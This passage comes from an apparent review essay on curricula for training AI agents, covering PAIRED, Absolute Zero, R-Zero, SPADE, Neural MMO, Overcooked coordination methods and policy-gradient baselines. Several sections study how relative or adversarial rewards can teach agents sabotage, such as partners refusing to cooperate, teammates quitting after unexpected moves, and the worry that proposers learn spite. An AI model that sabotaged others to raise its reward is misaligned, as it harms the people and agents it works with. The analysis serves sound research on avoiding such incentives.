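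Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimising worst-case regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists. The proof assumes that every success earns a higher reward than every failure, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of rewards within either group. A policy trained against a pure adversary has no such guarantee, because all policies do equally badly in an impossible environment.

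Regret compares two agents' returns, so PAIRED still uses relative objectives. In the formula R1 = X + λY, the antagonist has λ = −1, and so does the protagonist, whose training minimises the regret. But each of them runs the maze separately and can't affect the other's score, so maximising the difference amounts to maximising its own return. The designer's choices, however, do affect the protagonist, and the designer gets more reward when the protagonist fails at something the antagonist can do. If that teaches the designer anything undesirable, the developer can discard the designer after training and deploy only the protagonist.

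Measuring learnability does not require a second agent. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford and colleagues (2024) choose training levels directly by their learnability, p(1 − p). They take this definition from Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed, for two simple learning settings, that picking the most learnable level at each step is equivalent to greedily maximising the agent's expected improvement.

Each measure can go wrong where the other works. Guessing a coin toss has the highest possible learnability even though there is nothing to learn. Its regret is correctly zero, because the antagonist can't guess any better. But regret is also zero when both agents succeed half the time at a task they could eventually master, so the designer has no reason to set that task, even though its learnability is rightly the highest possible.

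### A second model that writes the tasks

Mazes have a fixed set of features to vary, but a language model can write tasks of almost any kind. Several recent methods therefore train one model to propose problems and another, or the same one, to solve them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both roles. In one type of problem, the model writes a short program and an input, and the Python interpreter runs the program to get the correct output. The model must then predict that output by reasoning. In other problems, it must find an input that gives a certain output or reconstruct a program from examples. The interpreter filters out programs that crash, use risky packages or give different results on two runs.

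As solver, the model earns 1 for a correct answer. As proposer, it earns a reward that depends on r̄, the solver's average success over several attempts:

r_propose = 1 − r̄ if 0 < r̄ < 1, and 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1

If the solver gets a problem right at least once, the proposer's reward and the solver's average success add up to 1. On these problems, the two roles are therefore playing a constant-sum game, apart from some penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers. If every attempt fails, both get nothing. This stops the proposer from writing impossible problems.

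The proposer's reward also discourages nearly impossible problems. If the solver makes n independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 0.26, so the proposer does best with problems that are hard for the solver, but not so hard that all eight attempts are likely to fail.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

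Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two separate copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver, and do without the interpreter. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer serves as the correct one. If p̂ is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger earns

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The next table compares this reward, without the penalty, with the alternatives. For R-Zero, a "success" means agreeing with the most common answer, so there is always at least one.

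| Solver's successes out of ten | Pure adversary (1 − p) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Learnability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's proposer gets more reward when the solver does worse, unless the solver fails completely. R-Zero's Challenger gets more reward when the Solver does worse only while the Solver succeeds more than half the time. Below that point, the Challenger and the Solver both get more reward when the Solver does better.

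Some opposition between proposer and solver is hard to avoid, because a proposer rewarded for the solver's success would write trivial problems. But a reward that peaks at an intermediate success rate gives the proposer no general incentive to make the solver fail. The proposer's incentives could matter in Absolute Zero, where the same weights serve as both proposer and solver, so the developer can't discard one and keep the other. The idea that writing hard problems teaches a model anything like spite is at least as speculative as the original worry about relative objectives, and a difficult exercise does its solver no obvious harm.

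To test whether training the Challenger helps, R-Zero also trained a Solver on questions from an untrained Challenger. For a model with 4 billion parameters, average mathematics scores rose from 42.6 to 45.0 with the untrained Challenger and to 49.9 with the trained one. For a model with 8 billion, they rose from 48.6 to 52.1 and 53.7 respectively. Adapting the questions helped both models, but the larger one made most of its gain with questions that had not been adapted to it. R-Zero also keeps only questions on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. Without this filter, the smaller model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7, partly because low agreement often indicates a badly posed question.

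Other researchers doubt that success rates are a good enough guide. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that R-Zero's reward measures the solver's uncertainty, which may have little to do with whether solving the problem would teach the solver to use a tool. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the proposer when several solvers disagree, rather than when one solver is uncertain.

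### SPADE

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, address this by measuring whether a little help makes a difference. One language model again plays both roles. As designer, it writes a complete interactive environment as a Python program, including the rules, the rewards and the check for success. It also writes a hint that conveys the key idea without giving away the answer. As agent, it plays the environment 16 times with the hint and at least 16 times without it. The basic reward for the designer is

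r_D = average return with the hint − average return without it

This is PAIRED's regret with the hinted agent in place of the antagonist. The regret is zero in an impossible environment, where the hint doesn't help, and in an easy one, where the agent doesn't need it. In one audio example, the hint raised the agent's average return from 0.30 to 0.65, so the regret was 0.35.

Liu and colleagues used a reward that combines two terms. Regret, with negative values set to zero, has a weight of 0.4. The other term, with a weight of 0.6, is highest for environments that the agent wins between 40% and 60% of the time without a hint, and declines outside that range. The designer is therefore only partly opposed to the agent. Its reward rises when the unaided agent does worse relative to the hinted one, but the hint must also work, and the designer loses much of its reward if the unaided agent wins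 too rarely.

They prove that in an idealised version of this game, an agent at equilibrium performs as well as possible in every valid environment. If a gap remained in any environment, the designer could increase its reward by concentrating on it. The proof assumes that any agent with a hint does as well as the best available policy, and that an agent can learn to perform as well without the hint as with it. The first assumption failed in practice for the two smaller models, whose measured regret was below zero for long stretches of training. The theorem also covers only pure regret, not the blend, and doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium.

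Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on generated games, then averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning that it had not trained on.

| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50.2 |
| Fixed games written in advance by the same model | 51.4 |
| Fixed games written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| RLVE, a set of 400 hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty | 53.0 |
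| SPADE without its memory of past environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE without outside documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE with a reward for deviating from the agent's usual success rate | 55.9 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

A designer that adapts to the agent clearly did better than a stronger model that wrote all its games beforehand. In another run, the designer had no training or memory, and the average fell to 40.5, well below the untrained model. Because that run removed both training and memory, it doesn't show what training the designer contributes by itself. For all the modified versions of SPADE, Liu and colleagues report the best checkpoint on these same eight tests, which somewhat inflates their scores.

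The RLVE result suggests that difficulty is not all that matters. RLVE already adjusts how hard its tasks are, yet SPADE beat it by 5.3 points. The advantage seems to come partly from variety, since the average fell from 58.3 to 53.7 when SPADE's designer wrote games for two skills instead of six. Keeping the success rate near one half makes a task informative, but an agent that practises only a few kinds of task may still learn little that transfers to others, even at the ideal difficulty.

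### Keeping whatever passes

All the methods so far score tasks or agents and favour the higher scores, but Brant and Stanley's minimal-criterion coevolution (2017) does not rank them. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes one experiment with this method, which evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that tried to solve them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it.

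Suppose a mutation adds a wall to a maze and only one network in a hundred can still get through. The maze stays in the population and can reproduce. Even if that network can't solve any other maze, it is as eligible to reproduce as one that solves fifty. Rank-based selection would probably have eliminated it, along with whatever unusual skill got it through. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) reports Stanley's argument that this kind of threshold promotes diversity because it avoids aggressive optimisation.

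This mechanism is the furthest of the four from a relative objective. No network benefits when another fails, and every maze depends on some network solving it. A developer must still decide which members to remove when a population is full, and removing the lowest scorers would reintroduce ranking.

The weakness is that nothing pushes either population towards greater difficulty. Easy mazes and mediocre networks could satisfy both criteria forever, so progress depends on mutations happening to produce harder mazes. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that a survival threshold provides no gradient, which neural network training usually relies on. Thresholds can also waste computation. Dennis and colleagues criticise POET, a successor that uses a manually chosen reward range, for generating and testing many environments only to discard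 those that fall outside it.

For language models, minimal criteria have so far been more useful as a safeguard. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses one filter to remove models that produce gibberish and another to remove tasks that no model in the population can solve.

### How much a curriculum can save

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang et al., 2026) proves that choosing tasks by the learner's own performance can make training much more efficient, with no opponent involved. The learner has a supply of problems and a verifier that checks whether a final answer is correct. The goal is to answer all but a fraction ε of such problems correctly. In the first setting, the learner can also request worked solutions from a teacher, which are expensive. The standard approach requests one for every training problem, while the paper's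 algorithm, AutoTune, requests one only where the verifier shows that it would be useful.

AutoTune trains a series of models that will eventually vote on each answer. It aims for each new model to be right on three quarters of the problems it trains on, and it weights each problem by how much the new model's answer would improve the chance that the final vote is correct. With three models, the weights work out as follows:

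1. The first model trains on all problems equally.
2. The second gives three times as much weight to a problem that the first got wrong as to one it got right.
3. The third trains only on problems on which the first two split. If both were right, the vote is already won, and if both were wrong, a third vote can't save it.

This is the same preference for problems of intermediate difficulty, but here it follows from trying to win as many votes as possible. A real run needs more models, and their number grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

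Let d measure how complex the class of possible models is, and let ε be the target error. Without a curriculum, the learner needs roughly d/ε worked solutions, and in the worst case it can't do better. With AutoTune it needs roughly d, so the number barely depends on the target accuracy. It still needs about d/ε problems and as many verifier calls, but these are easier to obtain than worked solutions.

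The second setting has no teacher. The learner starts from a reference model that produces the correct reasoning with probability at least 1/C on every problem, and it generates attempts until the verifier accepts one. The number of attempts generated falls from roughly dC/ε to roughly dC + d/ε. The learner needs extra attempts to make up for a weak starting model about once, instead of again for every further gain in accuracy.

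Here is what the formulas give for d = 100 and C = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Target accuracy | Worked solutions without a curriculum | With one | Generated attempts without a curriculum | With one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000,000 | 110,000 |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 100 | 100,000,000 | 200,000 |

The factors left out could be large, so the table shows how the requirements grow, not how large they would be in practice. The theorems also assume that some model in the class answers everything correctly, the verifier is never wrong, each problem has only one correct answer, and the models are deterministic, which language models usually aren't. For models whose answers are partly random, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a similar reduction in the number of worked solutions needed, but they guarantee only that the learner is right at least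 60% of the time on all but a fraction ε of problems. If each problem has only one correct answer, taking the learner's most common answer over many attempts restores high accuracy.

The savings apply only to final answers. A learner that has to reproduce the teacher's reasoning step by step still needs about d/ε worked solutions, because the verifier can't check the steps.

The more important limit for the argument about rivals is that the supply of problems never changes. The theorems show how a learner can master a given range of problems more efficiently, but they don't cover what it should do next. If the reference model almost never solves a certain kind of problem, the filtering excludes it. A developer with a fixed goal and a good supply of problems gets a strong result without competition, but open-ended growth requires another source of new problems.

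### Who supplies the tasks and the checker

A defender of self-play can object that every method above needs someone to supply problems and a way to score the answers, while a game provides both. In Go, the opponent's moves create new problems and the rules determine who won. Ranked Reward needs a puzzle generator and a formula for the size of the container. PAIRED needs a simulator with features to vary, and Rajaraman and colleagues' method needs a stock of problems and a perfect verifier. These can be costly to build. Liu and colleagues cite reports that major AI companies have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments.

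The objection is weaker for the checker than for the tasks, because one Python interpreter can check any number of programs, and writing programs is a skill that developers want models to learn anyway. Games also take work to build. For hide-and-seek, someone at OpenAI had to create the walls, ramps and boxes that the game depended on.

When no program can check the answer, the rewards that replace winning are less reliable than a win in Go, which is decided by the rules. R-Zero rewards the Solver for agreeing with its own most common answer, so it can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. SPADE's designer writes the check for success as part of the environment. Automatic tests catch programs that don't run, but a program can run and still reward the wrong thing.

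The objection is strong when it concerns the supply of tasks, because a model that writes its own problems tends to repeat itself. SPADE counters this by giving the designer a new document to build on each time, taken from a collection of 15,000 web pages, forum posts and textbooks on mathematics and science. By one measure of diversity, 100 of the resulting environments were as varied as about 68 completely different ones. Without the documents, they were only as varied as 4, and late in one run the designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. The designer's reward kept the difficulty right, but most of the variety came from texts that people had written.

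## The case that absolute and welfare objectives also produce a curriculum

SPADE relied on human-written texts for variety, whereas the hosts and parasites in Avida kept changing each other's tasks even though neither side was rewarded for the other's losses. This suggests a third position, that the curriculum comes from the presence of other learners, and that a developer can keep those learners but stop rewarding them for outdoing one another.

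### Crowding under absolute objectives

An agent rewarded only for its own harvest still faces a harder task when its neighbours improve. Suppose two agents gather from a patch of 12 berries at the same speed and get 6 each. If one doubles its speed, it gets 8 and the other gets 4. The slower agent has to double its speed too to get back to 6.

*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat et al., 2018) introduced the method mentioned earlier, which relies on this kind of pressure. The method uses many copies of an environment, called islands, and one or more species, each made up of individuals that share a neural network. After every episode, each species moves some of its individuals towards the islands where they earned the most reward, while a separate term in the update keeps a few on the other islands. A policy that works well on an empty island therefore causes more individuals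 to move there. The total number of individuals in each species is fixed, so its population can grow on one island only by shrinking elsewhere. For the same reason, a species can't take another's places by lowering the other's score, as it could under rank-based selection.

The researchers tested the method on a game called Clamity. Each player starts as a swimming larva and can settle at any time to become a clam, which can't move. A settled clam grows a shell and earns reward by filtering food. Nutrient-rich patches lie more than ten steps from the start. An episode lasts 250 steps, so a larva that settles on step t without reaching a patch earns roughly 250 − t times its feeding rate. Settling a step earlier always earns slightly more, so a lone learner that follows its rewards soon settles on the first step and never finds the patches.

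When other players are present, settling right away no longer works, because clams whose shells touch get no food. The larvae learn to swim apart, and some reach the patches. No clam benefits from starving a neighbour here, since touching shells harm both.

The researchers measured what the agents had learned by having one individual of each species play alone. Agents trained in crowds with changing population sizes consistently swam to a patch. Agents trained alone never learned to do this without a curiosity bonus, and with one they reached a patch only occasionally. This test is better evidence than a tournament because the score doesn't depend on beating anyone.

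Most of the benefit may come from crowding rather than from population growth. Agents trained in a fixed population of 32 also found the patches, though apparently less reliably, and they later went back to settling immediately. The researchers chose 32 because the populations on the best islands had tended to stabilize near that size, so growing the populations had at least let them choose a size without guessing.

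Other learners can create opportunities as well as obstacles. In a second game, Allelopathy, shrubs of different types suppress each other's growth, and an agent earns more by eating the same type repeatedly. An agent that specialises in one type clears space for the other types, which helps the agents that eat them. Four species of agents with separate networks earned more than a single species, both in total and per individual, because each could learn one speciality.

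### Neural MMO

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, studied crowding on a larger scale, in a simulation modelled on online role-playing games. An agent receives a reward of 1 for every time step it stays alive, and it needs food and water to survive. Water is unlimited, but once an agent has taken the food from a forest tile, the tile has only a 2.5% chance of regrowing at each step. A single agent can survive easily, but a crowd soon strips the nearest forest.

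The researchers trained groups with maximum sizes of 16, 32, 64 and 128, then put the resulting agents into the same world and compared how long they lived. Agents from larger groups always lived longer. On a fixed map, larger groups also explored more of the terrain, and when the researchers trained eight populations with separate networks, each tended to occupy its own region. On randomly generated maps, groups of every size explored well, so the larger groups' advantage there must have come from something other than exploration.

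These tournaments are weaker evidence of general skill than the solo test in Clamity, because an agent may live longer simply by taking food from others more effectively. The larger groups also contained more separately trained populations, so the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of group size from that of the number of populations.

Neural MMO also shows that agents still fight under absolute objectives. Each point of damage an agent inflicts transfers one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker, so attacking can extend the attacker's life. If combat destroyed the victim's food instead, an agent would have a reason to attack only when attacking left it more to eat or made it safer.

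Suarez and colleagues call competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself", because the environment has to contain something worth discovering. Later versions of the environment gave agents more to discover. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) restated the findings on exploration and added a progression system. By the time of *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023), agents could also trade, wear equipment and hunt computer-controlled characters, in worlds that could hold more than 1,000 agents. People had to build these features before crowding could give agents a reason to use them.

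### Problems inside a group

Cooperation can create new problems too. In their paper on autocurricula, Leibo and colleagues call a challenge endogenous when it comes from conflict or poor coordination within a group rather than from a rival outside it. Their main example is a shared resource, such as a fishery, that each member has an incentive to overuse. A group can solve this with an institution, a system of rules, norms or beliefs that changes what members gain from each choice. But maintaining the institution is then a new problem, because every member would prefer to leave that work to the others.

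For example, suppose four agents share a pond. Any of them can clean it, which lowers its own reward by 1 but raises the total harvest by 2, split equally. An agent that cleans gets back 0.5 and so loses 0.5 overall, while the other three gain 1.5 between them. With absolute objectives nobody cleans, although each would gain 1 if all four did. Now suppose one agent can make everyone clean by threatening fines, which lowers its own reward by 0.4. The enforcer ends up with 0.6 and the others with 1, so each agent does better if another one is the enforcer. If they appoint one, they then have to make sure it does its job.

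Leibo and colleagues suggest that this sequence may never end, because solving a social dilemma in one place creates another elsewhere. Each solution they consider has a drawback. Punishment takes little effort only where cheating is easy to detect, coordinated punishment requires organisation, and reputation systems give members a reason to fake a good reputation. They cite small societies with norms against leaving enforcement to others, and simulations in which some agents learned to punish overuse of a shared resource. This evidence supports the first steps of the sequence but not the claim that it continues, and they list a formal version of that claim among the open questions. They also expect competition between groups to push members towards cooperation, so their account still relies partly on competition.

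Most of this curriculum depends on absolute objectives, not welfare objectives. If each agent also gives weight λ to the scores of the other three, cleaning the pond changes its reward by −0.5 + 1.5λ, which is positive when λ is above one third. At λ = 1 every agent cleans without an enforcer, so problems of enforcement never arise. A welfare objective therefore removes free-riding as a source of new tasks. The agents still have to coordinate, which may be hard in a large group but can have a permanent solution.

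### Why partners with a shared reward stop learning

In many cooperative games all players receive the same score, so absolute and welfare objectives coincide, just as absolute and relative objectives do in a constant-sum game. The results below from such games therefore apply to both absolute and welfare objectives.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why self-play tends to stall in cooperative games, although it keeps producing new situations in zero-sum games. When a cooperative game has several good solutions and two copies of an agent have found one, both get less reward if either tries another. They settle on a private convention, such as always moving clockwise around the kitchen, and have no reason to find out what would happen with a partner that moves anticlockwise.

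The damage shows when agents from separate training runs have to work together. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a game in which four agents start in the middle of a 5 by 5 grid and have to reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, all equally good if every agent follows the same one. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other runs. Their training score was nearly perfect, so it didn't show how much they still had to learn.

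### Looking for flaws without rewarding sabotage

The obvious remedy is to copy what works in zero-sum games and train a partner to find the agent's weaknesses. If the partner's reward rises when the team does badly, however, it can simply refuse to cooperate. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage and illustrate it with a small game of the following kind, in which both players receive the score shown:

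| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner that minimizes the score always plays E, and the agent learns nothing because A and B do equally badly. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the partner to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best reply to something the agent could do. C is the best reply to A, and D to B, but E is never the best reply. The partner can now lower the score only by choosing the convention that the agent follows less often. If the agent plays A with probability q, its average score is q against C and 1 − q against D. The highest average it can guarantee is 0.5, by playing each action half the time.

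Checking this condition directly would be impractical in a game with long sequences of moves. Rational Policy Gradient gets around the problem by adding another learner, the manipulator. The adversarial partner never trains to hurt the agent. It trains mainly to score well with the manipulator, which behaves in whatever way will lead the partner to learn an awkward but sensible convention. One round of training goes as follows:

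1. The partner plays with the manipulator and updates its policy to raise their shared score.
2. The updated partner plays with the agent.
3. The manipulator changes its own behaviour so that the partner's next update will lower the score in step 2.
4. The agent trains to raise that score.

In step 3, the algorithm must calculate how the manipulator's actions affect the partner's learning as well as the partner's immediate reward. Training also includes a little play between the partner and the agent, so that the manipulator can't succeed just by leaving the partner unprepared for anyone else.

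The method found a real weakness in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. In a small kitchen, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner the method produced. This partner moved anticlockwise, while the agent expected clockwise movement, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

Rational Policy Gradient also exposed false variety in policies trained with an older method, adversarial diversity. That method trains policies to score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other, in the hope that they will learn different conventions. In the same kitchen, its policies scored 240 with themselves but only 1.25 with each other, because they stood in front of the plates. With manipulators added, both scores were 240, which suggests that this kitchen has few incompatible conventions. In a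 kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, agents trained with manipulators worked almost perfectly with partners from every method tested, while self-play agents often scored close to zero with unfamiliar partners.

Lauffer and colleagues also measured how well agents withstood two attacks in a game where two players score 1 for presenting coins of the same colour. Both attacks used manipulators. One searched for a partner with which the agent scored badly, and the other for a partner with which the agent scored badly but another agent scored well.

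| Training method | Score in training | Low-score attack | Regret attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training with manipulator | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED with manipulator | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity with manipulators | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

Adversarial training failed completely without manipulators but worked with them. However, the version of adversarial diversity that did so well in the kitchens was barely more robust to the regret attack than self-play was. The low-score attack didn't find weaknesses consistently, so the 0.96 for self-play doesn't prove that self-play is robust.

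The method also takes a lot of compute. Adversarial diversity took about twice as long as ordinary training because it trains two agents, and adding manipulators made it roughly three times slower again. Training needed large batches to stay stable, and Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the partners it produces are always rational. The main attraction for a developer worried about spite is that only the manipulator, which the developer discards after training, has an incentive to make the agent fail.

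*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) allows more opposition. Its algorithm alternates between training an agent and generating teammates that the agent works with badly. It rewards a teammate for regret, defined as the teammate's score with its best possible partner minus its score with the agent. On its own, this would still encourage sabotage. A teammate could cook perfectly as long as its partner made exactly the moves it expected, and stop for good after any other move. If the teammate scored 100 with its best partner and 0 with the agent, the regret would be 100, but the agent could learn nothing from play after the teammate had stopped.

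ROTATE therefore measures regret from every situation that comes up in training, and rewards the teammate for being able to do well from that situation with some partner. In a simple test game with 341 possible situations, teammates trained on ordinary regret almost always chose sabotage in more than a third of them, while ROTATE's teammates almost never did. ROTATE's agent had the highest average score with unfamiliar teammates on five of six tasks. The exception was a kitchen where two cooks can do well by working separately.

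Wang and colleagues also varied how strongly they rewarded teammates for competence. The most cooperative teammates produced the highest scores during training, but agents trained with somewhat less cooperative ones did better with unfamiliar partners. Training with less than fully cooperative partners therefore seems to help even when the final goal is cooperation.

### Varying the partners and the kitchens

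Partners can be difficult without looking for the agent's flaws. Kang and colleagues train partners that lose reward for approaching a randomly chosen situation, such as standing in a particular part of the kitchen, so they must find another way to do the same job. The main agent trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself, always for the ordinary shared reward. In the game with four goals, this raised the score with agents from other runs from 77 to 957. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with a population of self-play agents, reached only 236, probably because its partners covered too few of the 24 assignments.

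The gains in Overcooked were smaller but still large. These are average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Self-play agents with copies | Self-play agents with strangers | New method with copies | New method with strangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |

In the first two, the agents also did better with copies of themselves, so the varied partners apparently helped them find better ways to play as well as become more adaptable. Kang and colleagues tuned the method separately for each environment, which may have inflated its results. The choice of obstacles also matters, since blocking situations at random, including ones the task requires, lowered the score with strangers in Counter Circuit from 168 to 119.

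Jha and colleagues kept the single self-play partner and varied the environment. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and trained an agent with a copy of itself across them. A habit like always moving clockwise is less useful when the layout keeps changing, so they expected the agent to learn more general rules, such as keeping out of its partner's way. In the five standard kitchens, which it had never seen, the agent worked better with strangers on average than agents that had trained there. In a study with 80 people, it scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than the best method trained on the test kitchens, although participants rated it the more pleasant partner.

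Kang and colleagues found a smaller benefit. In four of the standard kitchens, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play averaged about 160 with strangers, while agents trained on varied kitchens averaged 132 despite a hundred times as much training.

Varied environments don't always prevent private conventions either. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many different goal positions coped well with new positions, but not with new partners. They then trained another agent with a pool of such partners, saved at early, middle and late stages of training, while still varying the environment. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, this agent scored about twice as much as the self-play agents. The method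 also scored higher than five others when its agents played Overcooked with 73 people. Training the agent to predict what would happen next clearly helped, perhaps because it had to anticipate its partner's moves.

In this last method, the pool of partners is fixed before the main agent starts learning, and a human-designed generator produces the kitchens. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of partners and kitchens limits how well the agent can perform. ROTATE and Rational Policy Gradient come closer to an autocurriculum because their partners respond to what the agent has learned, but both methods create this response by rewarding another learner when the agent fails.

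## Which part of competition produces the training signal

ROTATE's teammates keep learning, affect the agent's score and earn more when the agent fails. Most competitive training combines features like these, so when it works, it is hard to tell which of them the agent learned from. Four are worth separating:

- The opponents improve during training.
- One player's actions can change another player's score.
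- The reward is a difference between scores.
- The developer keeps or copies the players that rank highest.

Earlier examples combine them in different ways:

| Training | Opponents improve | Actions affect others' scores | Reward for a difference | Selection by rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide-and-seek | Yes | Yes | Yes, but equivalent to own score | No |
| Neural MMO | Yes | Yes | No | No |
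| PAIRED's two maze runners | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Population-based training on single-player tasks | No opponents | No | No | Yes |

A developer who drops relative objectives changes only the last two columns. What they directly lose therefore depends on what the difference in scores and the ranking add, and algebra gives part of the answer.

### Subtracting a score the agent can't affect

As before, the slope of the agent's average score with respect to θ, one of the network's adjustable numbers, is the covariance of its score X and s, the slope of the log-probability of its actions. If the developer subtracts some number b from the score, the slope becomes

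Cov(X − b, s) = Cov(X, s) − Cov(b, s)

The last term is zero if b doesn't depend on what the agent does. Take a single decision, and let π(a) be the probability of action a and π′(a) the slope of that probability. Then s is π′(a)/π(a), and its average over actions is

Σ π(a) × π′(a)/π(a) = Σ π′(a) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1, so if some rise, others must fall by the same total. Multiplying every term by the same b still gives zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which gives this derivation, calls b a baseline and stresses that it is not a way of shaping the reward. It changes how noisy the estimate of the slope is, but not what the agent is learning to do.

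The argument fails if b depends on the action, because b then can't be taken outside the sum, as *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) points out. A rival's score depends on the action whenever the agent can affect that score. If b is the rival's score Y, the slope becomes the slope of the agent's average score minus the slope of the rival's, so training also reinforces actions that lower Y.

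In the earlier sabotage example, the scores are (5, 5) without sabotage and (4, 1) with it. Here is what happens if the developer subtracts different things from agent 1's score:

| Subtracted from agent 1's score | Reward for leaving the rival alone | Reward for sabotage | Effect of training on sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5 | 4 | Less |
| The rival's average in earlier games (5) | 0 | −1 | Less |
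| The rival's score in this game | 0 | 3 | More |

The second and third rows both compare agent 1 with its rival, but only the third rewards sabotage. Under the second, sabotage would lower the rival's average in later games and so raise agent 1's later rewards. The increase would be the same whatever agent 1 did in those games, so it would not lead the algorithm to strengthen sabotage.

### Why comparisons still help

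Training can depend on a baseline even though the baseline doesn't change the objective. *SPIRAL*, which trains one language model to play both sides of simple games, subtracts a running average of past results for each game and each role. Suppose the player who moves first at noughts and crosses wins 60% of games and loses 20%. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, the first player's average reward is 0.4 and the second's is −0.4. Without a baseline, the updates tend to reinforce the first player's moves and discourage the second player's, whether or not the moves were good. These effects cancel over enough games, but they make any single batch noisy.

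Training remained stable with the baseline. When the researchers removed it, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves, and its accuracy on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. Training can therefore require a comparison even when it doesn't require a relative objective.

Comparing the agent with another agent can also reduce noise, even when neither can affect the other. Suppose two agents run the same maze separately. The maze's difficulty adds the same random amount, with variance 9, to both scores, and each agent's own luck adds a variance of 1. Each score has a variance of 10, but the difference between the scores has a variance of only 2, because the difficulty cancels out.

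GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem, works on this principle. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the group's average reward replaces the critic, a second network that predicts how well the model should do. They prove that, in the limit, GRPO does as well as an ideal version that knows the true expected reward.

There is a small complication, because the group average includes the attempt itself and so does depend on its actions. With G attempts, however,

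own reward − group average = (G − 1)/G × (own reward − average of the others)

With eight attempts, this only multiplies the signal by 7/8. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that the factor disappears once the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. That division changes the objective but does not reward harm. If p is the success rate on a right-or-wrong problem, dividing the slope of p by √(p(1 − p)) gives the slope of 2 arcsin √p. The new objective gives more weight to very easy and very hard problems, but it still rises with p and contains no term for any other attempt's success.

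It matters that the attempts are separate. If a developer applied the same formula to two players in one game, the group average would be (X + Y)/2, and each player's reward would be half the difference between their score and the other player's. This relative objective would reward sabotage.

### Why the difference adds nothing to Go

In a two-player constant-sum game, X + Y always equals some total c, so

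X − Y = X − (c − X) = 2X − c

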